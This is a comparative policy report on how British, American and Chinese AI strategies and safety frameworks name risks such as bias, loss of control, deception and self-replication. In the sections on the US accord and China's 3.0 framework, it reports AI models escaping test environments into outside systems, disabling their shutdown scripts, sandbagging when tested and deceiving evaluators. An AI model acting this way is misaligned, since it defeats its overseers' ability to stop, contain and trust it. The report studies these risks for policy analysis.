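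### Fifty-six countries on eight themes

The most current comparison is Antoine and Chalmers's *How countries write their AI futures*, published on the *LSE Business Review*, a London School of Economics blog. They took the latest strategy from each of the 56 countries that have one in x.Machina, an AI policy database they co-founded, and scored each text on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scores are based on meaning rather than keywords, so two governments can score alike while using different vocabulary.

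They built two measures from the eight scores. Governance orientation is the balance between language about ethics and regulation and language about growth and innovation. Functional emphasis is the weight a text gives to delivering results, including growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure. Growth and innovation count in both measures, so dwelling on growth changes a strategy's score on both.

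The countries fall into four clusters, which Antoine and Chalmers set against the usual division into American, European and Chinese models:

| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia |
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | United States, Britain, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia |
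| Low-salience (ethics and regulation) | Finland, United Arab Emirates, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi |

None of the eight themes is a risk. All six risks compared here would fall under ethics and regulation, so a strategy with many warnings about uncontrollable AI could score the same as one with many promises about fair hiring. The clusters describe priorities well enough, but a country's cluster doesn't indicate which risks its government names. The researchers chose the themes for another purpose, so the lack of a theme for loss of control is not evidence of whether the strategies mention it.

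Antoine and Chalmers also show that a country's position on their map depends on which document represents it. They use the 2025 action plan for the United States, and say that the shorter, narrower legislative recommendations of March 2026 would place it elsewhere. A count of the risks a country names would also depend on the document chosen.

Few comparisons rate how much attention national strategies give to safety itself. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) is one, and it found that attention to safety in African strategies was uneven and mostly confined to near-term risks.

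### Strategies that nobody read

Most of these samples also leave out strategies that researchers could not read in English. Papyshev and Yarime dropped seven for this reason, including those of Brazil, Italy and Poland. Bradley and colleagues could not review four, including Indonesia's. *Good AI for Good* (2022), which compares Nordic and other strategies with the UN's development goals, omits China's because the researchers found no suitable English text.

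Faveri and Bhasin report excluding 11 strategies because of language, but that figure may be too low, since their appendix lists 20 countries with a strategy in another language. If the appendix is right, and they left out all 20 along with the ten countries whose strategies they could not obtain, their comparison omits about a third of the countries with a strategy.

Six of the nine Latin American strategies on the list are in Spanish, including those of Argentina, Colombia and Uruguay. Bradley and colleagues read all three and found that each stresses respect for human rights throughout. Leaving them out would make attention to human rights look rarer than it is, and nobody knows whether including the unread strategies would similarly change the counts for the four risks.

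Comparisons can include strategies written in other languages by using translations. For their study of the Gulf states, *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) paid for professional translations of the Arabic strategies, then had the results translated back into Arabic as a check. Counting rarely named risks requires the same care, because a careless translation could turn a warning about AI escaping human control into an ordinary sentence about supervision.

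## The United Kingdom: from the 2021 strategy to the 2025 action plan

Papyshev and Yarime classed Britain as a promoter of AI, but in its *National AI Strategy* (2021) the UK government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can, and a non-aligned one would pursue goals that conflict with theirs. Over the next four years, the government wrote less about the subject in its strategies and then stopped mentioning it, while doing more practical work on it.

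### Long-term risk in the 2021 strategy

The passage is best coded as naming loss of control, with a note that the case is borderline. The ministers never describe a system that people cannot stop, so a strict coder might not record the risk. But they write of extreme risks from AGI, and they want to protect the country both from "bad actors using AI" and from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". A non-aligned AGI is also the standard example of a system acting outside human control. The subject comes up in the introduction, at the end of the governance chapter and in the lists of actions, but not in the ministers' foreword, which is about growth and making Britain an AI superpower.

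The government also promised to set up horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change, within six months to improve its knowledge of AI safety. The Office for AI, then the unit in charge of AI policy, would coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across government, including whether officials had enough technical expertise. On the slowest of the three timetables, officials would work with national security bodies, the armed forces and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks. These measures would have taught the government more about the danger, but they didn't oblige developers to do anything, and ministers attached no sum of money to them.

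The 2021 National AI Strategy gave priority to the risks of existing systems. It warned that unrepresentative training data could entrench new forms of bias, and it promised a standard for how public bodies disclose their use of algorithms. It also listed AI's power to undermine privacy among the public's concerns. To protect privacy, it relied on existing data protection law, which the government was then consulting on changing, partly because firms found it confusing.

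Two passages come close to other risks without naming them. One is about deepfakes. In the other, ministers promise to resist the use of AI "in the service of authoritarianism and repression". This is close to the risk of concentration of power, but it concerns governments that are already repressive and want a better tool, and ministers don't suggest that AI would make their control permanent.

### One line in the 2023 white paper

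The strategy promised a white paper, a formal statement of policy, on AI regulation by early 2022. The UK government published it in March 2023 as *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The white paper dropped the pledge to take non-aligned AGI seriously. Instead, a box on risk assessment lists existential risks from AGI, alongside biological risks, as examples of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a new central team would monitor.

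In 2021 ministers had not said how likely the danger was. Now they called it unlikely, but gave no estimate or reason in the box. The next paragraph explains that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk instead of always intervening.

The white paper's main examples of risk are six invented scenarios:

- deepfake pornography
- a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity
- a biased credit-scoring tool
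- household devices that record conversations
- disinformation
- automated cyberattacks

None of them involves an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people running it and escapes their control. Ministers write that AI's autonomy can make its outputs "difficult to explain, predict, or control", but they are concerned there with who should answer for a bad medical or legal decision. A keyword search for "control" would find that passage but miss the box on AGI.

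The government addressed bias and privacy more fully. Fairness became one of five principles that regulators were to apply, and ministers said it covered both discrimination and the fair handling of personal data. These risks also suited the government's plan to work through existing regulators and, at first, without new legislation, because Britain had regulators for equality and data protection but none for AGI. Ministers expected gaps of this kind and asked the central team to find them and keep a register of AI risks for the whole economy. That register is separate from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies of every kind. The National Risk Register is not a strategy, and whether it includes loss of control needs to be checked separately.

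Later in 2023 the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and founded the AI Safety Institute. In its reply to the consultation, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, it described the institute as the first government-backed organisation of its kind in the world.

### The action plan and its asymmetric bet

After Labour won the 2024 election, the new government asked the entrepreneur Matt Clifford for a plan to make the most of AI. Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) made 50 recommendations. The plan is formally an independent report, but the UK government endorsed it the day it was published, in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025). Together, the two texts serve as a national strategy.

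Clifford does not mention AGI, loss of control, or AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves. His brief was opportunity, which partly explains this, but it is still fair to call these omissions because the plan's section on safe and trusted AI could have included a sentence on any of them. Doubt about the technology does not explain them, since Clifford expected AI to be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by 2029 if progress continued. He also expected systems that plan and act towards a goal to arrive "very soon".

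Clifford calls investing in AI an asymmetric bet because the risks of investing too little seem much greater than the risks of investing too much. If progress slows, Britain still gains from today's systems, and if it continues, Britain needs a stake in the technology or others will make the decisions. The argument is sound about the risk of wasting money, but it leaves out the case in which progress continues and the systems themselves become dangerous. Clifford would probably answer that a country with its own leading companies has influence over the safety of future AI, which he gives as one reason for wanting them. He does not say which dangers that influence would be needed to prevent.

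Clifford recommended more support for the institute and quick clarity on how the government would regulate the most advanced models. In their 2025 response, ministers promised to consult on legislation against the "critical risks" of the next generation of models and to give the institute a basis in law. This was the most forceful British measure of the period, but ministers again did not say what the risks were. They had named the danger in 2021, when they offered to study it. A coder who looks for measures only beside named risks would miss the 2025 promise.

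Other subjects were treated differently in later documents. The 2021 strategy gave three reasons for wanting a diverse AI workforce: everyone should share in the new economy, a narrow group of developers might build biased systems, and more talent is good for growth. The action plan also calls for more women in AI, but because parity would mean thousands of additional workers. Horizon scanning was for AI safety in 2021 and covered opportunities as well as risks in the white paper. In the action plan, it is a way for departments to keep up with useful AI products. Privacy remains in the action plan as one consideration in choosing which public data sets to open to AI developers, with synthetic data as a safeguard.

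Concentration of power comes up more directly than before, but ministers treated it as a chance for Britain to share in that power. They wrote that a few companies at the frontier were set to "wield outsized global influence" and that Britain had a window in which to "secure a stake". Their remedy was a new unit to back British champions. This addresses the narrower risk of dependence on foreign firms. Neither text raises the concern that a British champion might hold too much power.

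*Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". The cause of the shift is harder to establish. By 2025 a different party was in power, the institute existed and could take over advanced risks, and ministers had asked for a plan about opportunities. Any of these could explain the plan's omissions. Its positive view of AI can't explain them by itself, because every text since 2021 has presented AI as good on balance.

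### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

In 2021, ministers conceded that AGI might seem like science fiction. In an early account of its mission, the AI Safety Institute said that "AI safety isn't sci-fi" and proposed to measure whether powerful models might assist cyberattacks, manipulate populations or "resist human control". Loss of control therefore carried over from the strategy into the institute's work, as a subject for testing.

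On 14 February 2025, a month after the action plan, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). In a written statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025), Kyle argued that Britain could not have the economic benefits of AI unless it reduced the risks, and said that national security and protection from crime would guide its approach. He added that the new name better described what the team had always done, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding competition.

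In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's focus. All of these are crimes or attacks that people commit with the help of AI. From that list alone, a reader would conclude that the institute had dropped loss of control from its remit as well as bias.

The criticism was mostly about bias and the military. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, technology experts worried that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety'" towards national security. The words "deeply concerned" came from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the UK institute's partnership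 with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that using advanced models in defence could itself threaten national security because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

Kyle's claim of continuity is fairly convincing, since bias is not among the examples in the institute's early account of its mission. It is a weaker defence of the government's wider record on bias, because a funding competition is a much smaller commitment than a principle for every regulator, and the action plan, published a month earlier, had not mentioned bias.

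Loss of control remained on the UK's agenda. The AI Security Institute's research areas include systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has a chapter on loss of control and tracks how well models do on simplified versions of the steps needed to replicate themselves across computers. According to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the industry's trade body, techUK, the chapter is about risks that come from the models themselves when they behave in unintended ways.

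The record on deception is more mixed. The AI Security Institute's research area on human influence covers AI "being used to" deceive people, rather than AI systems that deceive people themselves. But in June 2026 the institute released a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose their identity when users ask. A system that regularly denied being an AI would itself be deceiving its users.

### The texts of 2026

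The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (January 2026) reports that the government had met 38 of the 50 commitments. It says the government had given the institute £240 million, and that the institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 advanced models. It lists the Alignment Project among the institute's achievements without saying what the project is for. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published six weeks earlier, explains that the project funds research into "potential loss of control". The progress report on the strategy therefore leaves out a risk that the government had already named in a factsheet about testing.

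The progress report also omits bias and the promised legislation and legal basis for the institute. MLex's *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026) noted that the government had completed only some of its regulatory tasks. In her foreword, the technology secretary Liz Kendall promises a future that works for everyone, "not just a few at the top", but this is a hope about sharing the gains and is too general to count as naming concentration of power as a risk.

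The government returned to AI risk in its autumn announcements. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, announced measures against the risks of "increasingly powerful AI". These included changes to legislation and a new response to incidents, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Twelve days later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package to spread opportunities, help British AI firms grow and keep the country safe from threats. Safety was again a headline aim of a national plan, though "threats" can mean hostile people as well as uncontrollable systems. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

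The table codes the passages on risk and governance in the five strategy texts up to January 2026.

| Document | Bias | Privacy | Loss of control | Deception by AI | Autonomous replication | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Strategy, 2021 | Yes, with measures | Yes, existing law | Yes (borderline), with plans to study it | Near miss: deepfakes | No | Near miss: repressive states |
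| White paper, 2023 | Yes, with measures | Yes, with measures | Yes (borderline), monitoring only | Near miss: deepfakes | No | No |
| Action plan, 2025 | No | Public data sets only | No | No | No | Narrower sense: foreign dependence |
| Government response, 2025 | No | Public data sets only | No, but a law against "critical risks" | No | No | Narrower sense: foreign dependence |
| One Year On, 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | No |

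## The United States: from the 2023 executive order to the plans of 2025 and 2026

Loss of control faded from British strategy texts over four years, but the United States dropped it in a day. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered loss of control, deception by AI and autonomous replication. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration's national plan, published six months later, presents none of the three as a danger, though it calls for research on how to control AI systems. Part of the subject returned in September 2026, after AI models had broken into outside computer systems.

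### Biden's order of 2023

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can bind companies only where an existing law allows it, and the next president can cancel it with a signature.

Biden's Executive Order 14110 opens by describing AI as holding both promise and peril. The harms listed in its introduction are fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. The risks that come from AI systems themselves appear much later, in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. The definition's three examples of such a threat are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting the "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception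 or obfuscation".

The last example covers both loss of control and deception. A strict coder might call it borderline, because the drafters don't say whether people could regain control and the deceiver could conceivably be a person using the model. But the list is about what models can do, so the more natural reading is that the model does the deceiving.

Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to make developers report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that applied until officials set a better one. The reports had to include safety test results and cover, among other subjects, "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Apart from requiring companies to share test results, the order relied heavily on voluntary commitments, according to an AFP report carried by Aletihad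 (2026). It gave the government no power to stop a model's release, even if the results were worrying.

The 2023 order had separate sections on privacy and bias. It directed agencies to review the personal information they buy from data brokers, and to give landlords, benefit programmes and federal contractors guidance on discrimination by algorithms. It addressed concentration of power in the narrower sense of market concentration. The concern was that dominant firms would use their chips, cloud storage and data to disadvantage competitors, and the order encouraged the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, to act.

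The order therefore names five of the six risks, with a measure for each, and the sixth in its narrower sense. No British strategy text covers the risks nearly as fully. Someone who coded only the order's introduction would have recorded little besides bias.

### The revocation and what replaced it

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's list of its AI orders on the site *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. He did so in "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders on subjects from climate to immigration. Three days later he signed a short replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI, told officials to undo any actions under Biden's order that stood in the way, and asked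 for an action plan within 180 days. The only flaw in AI systems that he mentions in the order is ideological bias.

Trump objected to the burdens that Biden's order placed on industry, and his revocation of it was not a judgment on each risk it named. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet, still calls the Biden policies "overreaching and harmful". The revocation also ended the reporting duty on weapons and cyberattacks, even though the new administration took both dangers seriously, as its own plan soon showed.

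In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), four months after Britain renamed its own. The department said the centre would focus on demonstrable risks and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

### Control as a research aim in the Action Plan

America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, is a full national AI strategy. It has more than 90 recommended actions and three pillars, which the White House site lists as accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading international diplomacy and security.

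The plan's innovation pillar includes a section on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability is the study of how a model works inside and why it produces a given output, and robustness is a model's ability to keep working when someone tries to trick it. The plan says the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood", so people often cannot predict what a model will do, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. It proposes a development programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also calls for the three subjects to have priority in the next federal research plan, but it attaches no sum of money.

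I would not code this passage as loss of control, and the reason is worth spelling out.

The plan describes a system that is hard to predict and therefore hard to use, but never one that acts against its operators and that nobody can stop. Much as in Britain, that risk is no longer listed among the dangers, but there is still a research programme on it. The programme covers "AI control", the term researchers use for methods of keeping a model from doing harm even if it is working against the people who run it. Such methods would be pointless if nobody thought a model might do that.

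Of the three examples in Biden's definition, the Trump administration kept weapons and cyberattacks and dropped the evasion of human control. America's AI Action Plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks in both remaining areas, and it asks CAISI to evaluate models for these risks together with developers. It also calls for institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

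The American administration does not name concentration of power as a risk, and concentrating power in the United States is close to being its goal. According to the White House site, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards", and the administration promises there that the United States will win. It expects to hold the power in which British ministers had hoped for a stake.

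### Bias becomes ideological bias

The Action Plan mentions bias, but in a different sense from Biden's executive order. In the order, bias meant algorithms that discriminate in hiring, housing or benefits, whereas in the plan it means models whose answers lean towards a political view. The plan recommends that federal agencies buy only from developers whose systems are objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". This comes close to naming bias as a risk but does not meet the definition used in this report.

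The line is harder to draw in the order Trump signed the same day, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Most of its examples concern accuracy, such as a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. But in one, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while making them for people of other races. That is unequal treatment by race, so a consistent coder has to record it as bias, whatever the politics of the person complaining.

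The Action Plan also asks the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023 to help organisations find and manage the risks of their AI systems. The revision would remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 version lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and separately tells organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion when deciding who handles AI risks. The request plainly covers the passage on diversity, but the one on fairness could survive. The plan does not ask NIST to remove its advice that people should be able to shut down systems that stray from their intended behaviour.

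Privacy appears mainly as a condition on the large scientific data sets the administration wants to build, and deepfakes appear as a problem of false evidence in court.

A researcher coding the main national text would have recorded five of the six risks in December 2024 but none in the full sense in August 2025. The technology had not changed enough to explain the difference. A single American document is therefore poor evidence of the country's view of AI risk, and any count of strategies should give each one's date and the government that issued it.

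### The order of June 2026

For most of the next year the administration worked against AI rules, especially state ones. According to the White House fact sheet, Trump signed an order in December 2025 to protect innovation from a costly patchwork of state laws. The legislative recommendations that followed in 2026 would pre-empt state AI laws and create no new regulators, according to the machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted them. If it did, they could override California's Senate Bill 53, which includes a duty to report loss of control.

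On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that allows the government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks before their release. Newsday (2026) reported that developers would take part voluntarily and that the vetting could last up to a month. Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he was worried about a similar policy, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the review period shrank from 90 days to 30 between the postponement and the signing, and quoted Politico's description of the change as a victory for the industry.

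Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, saw a sharp turn. Both readings are sound, since the order is a concession compared with the earlier draft and a real change from the policy of January 2025. Biden's order required companies to hand over their own test results, while Trump's asks them to let the government test their models but cannot require it.

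The order focuses on hacking. AGORA's summary of it, in *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), lists AI-enabled cyber defence, a cybersecurity clearinghouse and classified benchmarks for models, but not bias or privacy.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, each company should have four layers of checks:

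- internal controls on its models
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

The first layer contains the passage that matters for coding. Companies are to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models" during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Commerce Department had given CAISI the same three monitoring areas in 2025. The clause on hacking is new, and it covers what the model itself does rather than criminal use of it.

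Mascellino connects the wording to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported models that went beyond the limits of their tests. The companies' leaders had also been calling for slower development, citing the danger of losing control.

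The clause still does not quite name loss of control. A model that breaks into a server has acted outside its operators' intentions, but the signatories do not mention that people might be unable to regain control of the model. The clause comes closer than anything in the Action Plan, however, and it includes measures. Monitoring for alignment could also catch a model that deceives its testers, but the four layers do not mention deception.

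On the same day Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms* (2026) adds that the order covers correspondence and other non-statutory texts, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. A search of federal documents for "artificial intelligence" will therefore miss new texts. "Super intelligence" was until now a fair sign that a writer was thinking about systems far beyond human ability, but it may now refer to an ordinary chatbot.

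The table codes the four texts that set general direction. For the accord it covers the four layers.

| Text | Bias | Privacy | Loss of control | Deception by AI | Autonomous replication | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Yes, with measures | Yes, with measures | Yes (borderline), with a reporting duty | Yes, with a reporting duty | Yes, with a reporting duty | Narrower sense: market concentration |
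| Replacement order, January 2025 | Near miss: ideological bias | No | No | No | No | No |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Near miss: ideological bias | Scientific data sets only | No, but research on control | Near miss: deepfakes | No | No |
| Accord, September 2026 | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Near miss: unintended hacking, with measures | No | No | No |

### The case for racing, and the case against

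The administration's argument starts from rivalry between countries. If the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets the standards for everyone, falling behind is a safety risk, because another country will decide how the technology behaves. The Action Plan adds that good models already exist, and that the bottleneck is that large organisations are slow to use them. On this view, rules that add cost or uncertainty slow adoption further. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

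Trump also doubts that outsiders can inspect the technology. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes him saying it is "very hard" for someone to come in and get into such complex models. He has a point about expertise, but his doubt is hard to reconcile with an accord that requires outside auditors and an order that has the government vet models itself.

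The rivalry argument is strongest on weapons and dependence, where it matters a great deal who is ahead. It is much weaker on loss of control. An American model that escapes its operators is no safer than a foreign one, and a race gives each developer a reason to spend less time checking its models. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center makes this objection in Duball's article and calls for legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself.

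Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the research organisation RAND, accepts the competition but disputes what winning means. He expects AI accidents to become routine, because developers are putting unpredictable agents into systems that are already complex and tightly connected. The first country to reach very advanced AI would then see both benefits and costs over years, and a slower country that handles accidents better could end up ahead. He therefore argues that a good strategy should aim for net benefit. He treats a positive balance as something a government has to earn, whereas net-benefit framing takes it for granted. His argument fails if the leader gains a permanent advantage early on, because slower countries could then never catch up.

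The accord drew mixed reviews. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation that leaves questions open. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a signatory, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the companies as having accepted responsibility, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. According to the harsher analysis that IANS reported in November, the government will depend on assurances from the companies that build advanced systems until it can assess those systems independently. The accord has no means of enforcement, though the signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to write its terms into law later.

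Some of the critics want loss of control named explicitly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they understand its internal workings, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a rival proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories and the security agencies set hazard levels for AI within six months, similar to those for nuclear sites and dangerous pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, nearly the same list as in Biden's definition.

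The administration has kept its approach voluntary. On 3 December 2026 its AI task force and the companies agreed deadlines for the accord's four central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until the end of the month to hire their outside auditors. The auditors will assess whether each company's controls work as intended, but the company still decides what those controls should catch.

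## China: promotion in the plans, loss of control in the safety frameworks

Loss of control faded from the British and American strategies. It was never prominent in China's national plans, but a state standards committee, TC260, has described it in three successive safety frameworks since September 2024. The State Council, China's cabinet, writes most of the plans and wants AI used everywhere. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. A study that codes only national strategies will miss the frameworks. The European Union also promotes and controls AI in separate documents.

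### Plans to put AI everywhere

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Council also warned that AI would disrupt employment, strain law and social ethics, and intrude on privacy, and it told officials to watch jobs in the near term and ethics in the longer term. Its only promise on control was to keep AI "safe and controllable" (安全可控).

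That phrase alone comes close to naming loss of control as a risk, but does not name it. *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, interprets a similar slogan in a 2025 essay as a hint of concern about losing control of AI. But Chinese officials use the slogan for many technologies, and "controllable" can mean that a system works as designed or that no foreign supplier can cut it off.

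In August 2025 the State Council published its AI Plus policy (人工智能+), which aims to spread AI through research, industry, consumption, public services and government. The policy's target for 2030 is more than 90 per cent take-up of smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Its paragraph on safety names opaque models, invented answers and algorithmic discrimination, so it would count as naming bias but not loss of control. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, likens the policy to a flywheel in which innovation leads to applications and applications to more innovation. The academy's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on governing AI safety, argues that development will last only if the flywheel has a "safety core".

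The Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026 call for fully implementing AI Plus and improving laws, application rules and ethical guidelines. The proposals list AI among the fields in which China should strengthen its national security, without specifying the danger.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China presented at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, is addressed to other countries. Only one of its 13 sections is about safety governance, and most of the rest are about infrastructure, data, standards and help for poorer countries. But at the conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Party's Politburo on AI that April, warned that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

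At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, made the official case for pursuing both AI development and safety. He said that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence if the brakes are out of order, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. He also called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. By this argument, safety serves development, so the government can leave safety out of its plans and cover it in a separate text without abandoning it as a goal.

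### Three versions of the framework

The frameworks are not binding, and they are not national strategies under the definition used here. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a "toolbox" that prepared the ground for more detailed rules. The frameworks cover 安全, which means both "safety" and "security", so the distinction Britain and the United States drew when they renamed their institutes is hard to make in Chinese.

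TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, in the ethical category. In the English text, the committee warns that AI might start "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", become self-aware, and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". This clearly names both loss of control and autonomous replication. The committee also names bias and privacy, with measures for each, and warns that "certain countries" may cut off chips and software, which is concentration of power in the narrower sense. The framework does not name deception by AI. The closest passage concerns people who cannot tell whether they are dealing with an AI because it is not labelled.

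The committee ends the 2024 text with a table that matches each risk to technical countermeasures. The only one listed for loss of control is that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors should have emergency controls. Under separate guidelines, users in those sectors should keep AI under human authorisation. These rules are sensible for AI used in a power station, but they would do little about a model that copied itself out of a laboratory.

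The second version appeared in September 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reproduces the Chinese text of the framework's scenario, which begins with a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" (跃迁) in intelligence. The AI then acquires resources, copies itself (自我复制), becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humans for control. The leap is new and implies that people might get little warning. The scenario still does not include deception.

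The English versions suggest another change, from AI trying to "seize" control in 2024 to AI "competing with humanity" for it in 2025. This difference probably comes from the translation. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) describes the first version as also warning of AI "competing" with humans. It adds that the committee said such a future "could not be ruled out". The Chinese text of the second version includes that qualification (不排除), but the English has only "may".

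The second version also has a new principle, "trustworthy application and prevention of loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), and far more specific measures. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, highlights the requirement that people keep the final decision at critical stages, and "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Under the framework, developers should also regularly test models for the risk of loss of control. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the committee also introduced five grades of risk, up to "extremely serious", based on the application, its scale and how intelligent the system is.

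TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, goes further on deception than any British or American strategy text. The committee's list of inherent model risks includes systems that acquire permissions and resources without authorisation to finish a task, actively deceive evaluators (主动欺骗评测人员), hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the script meant to shut them down, others performed worse on purpose when they noticed they were being tested, and some broke out of a test environment and into outside systems to improve their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests.

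| | 1.0, 2024 | 2.0, 2025 | 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" | "Emergence of AI self-awareness and loss of human control" | Behaviour that departs from expectations (行为偏离预期) |
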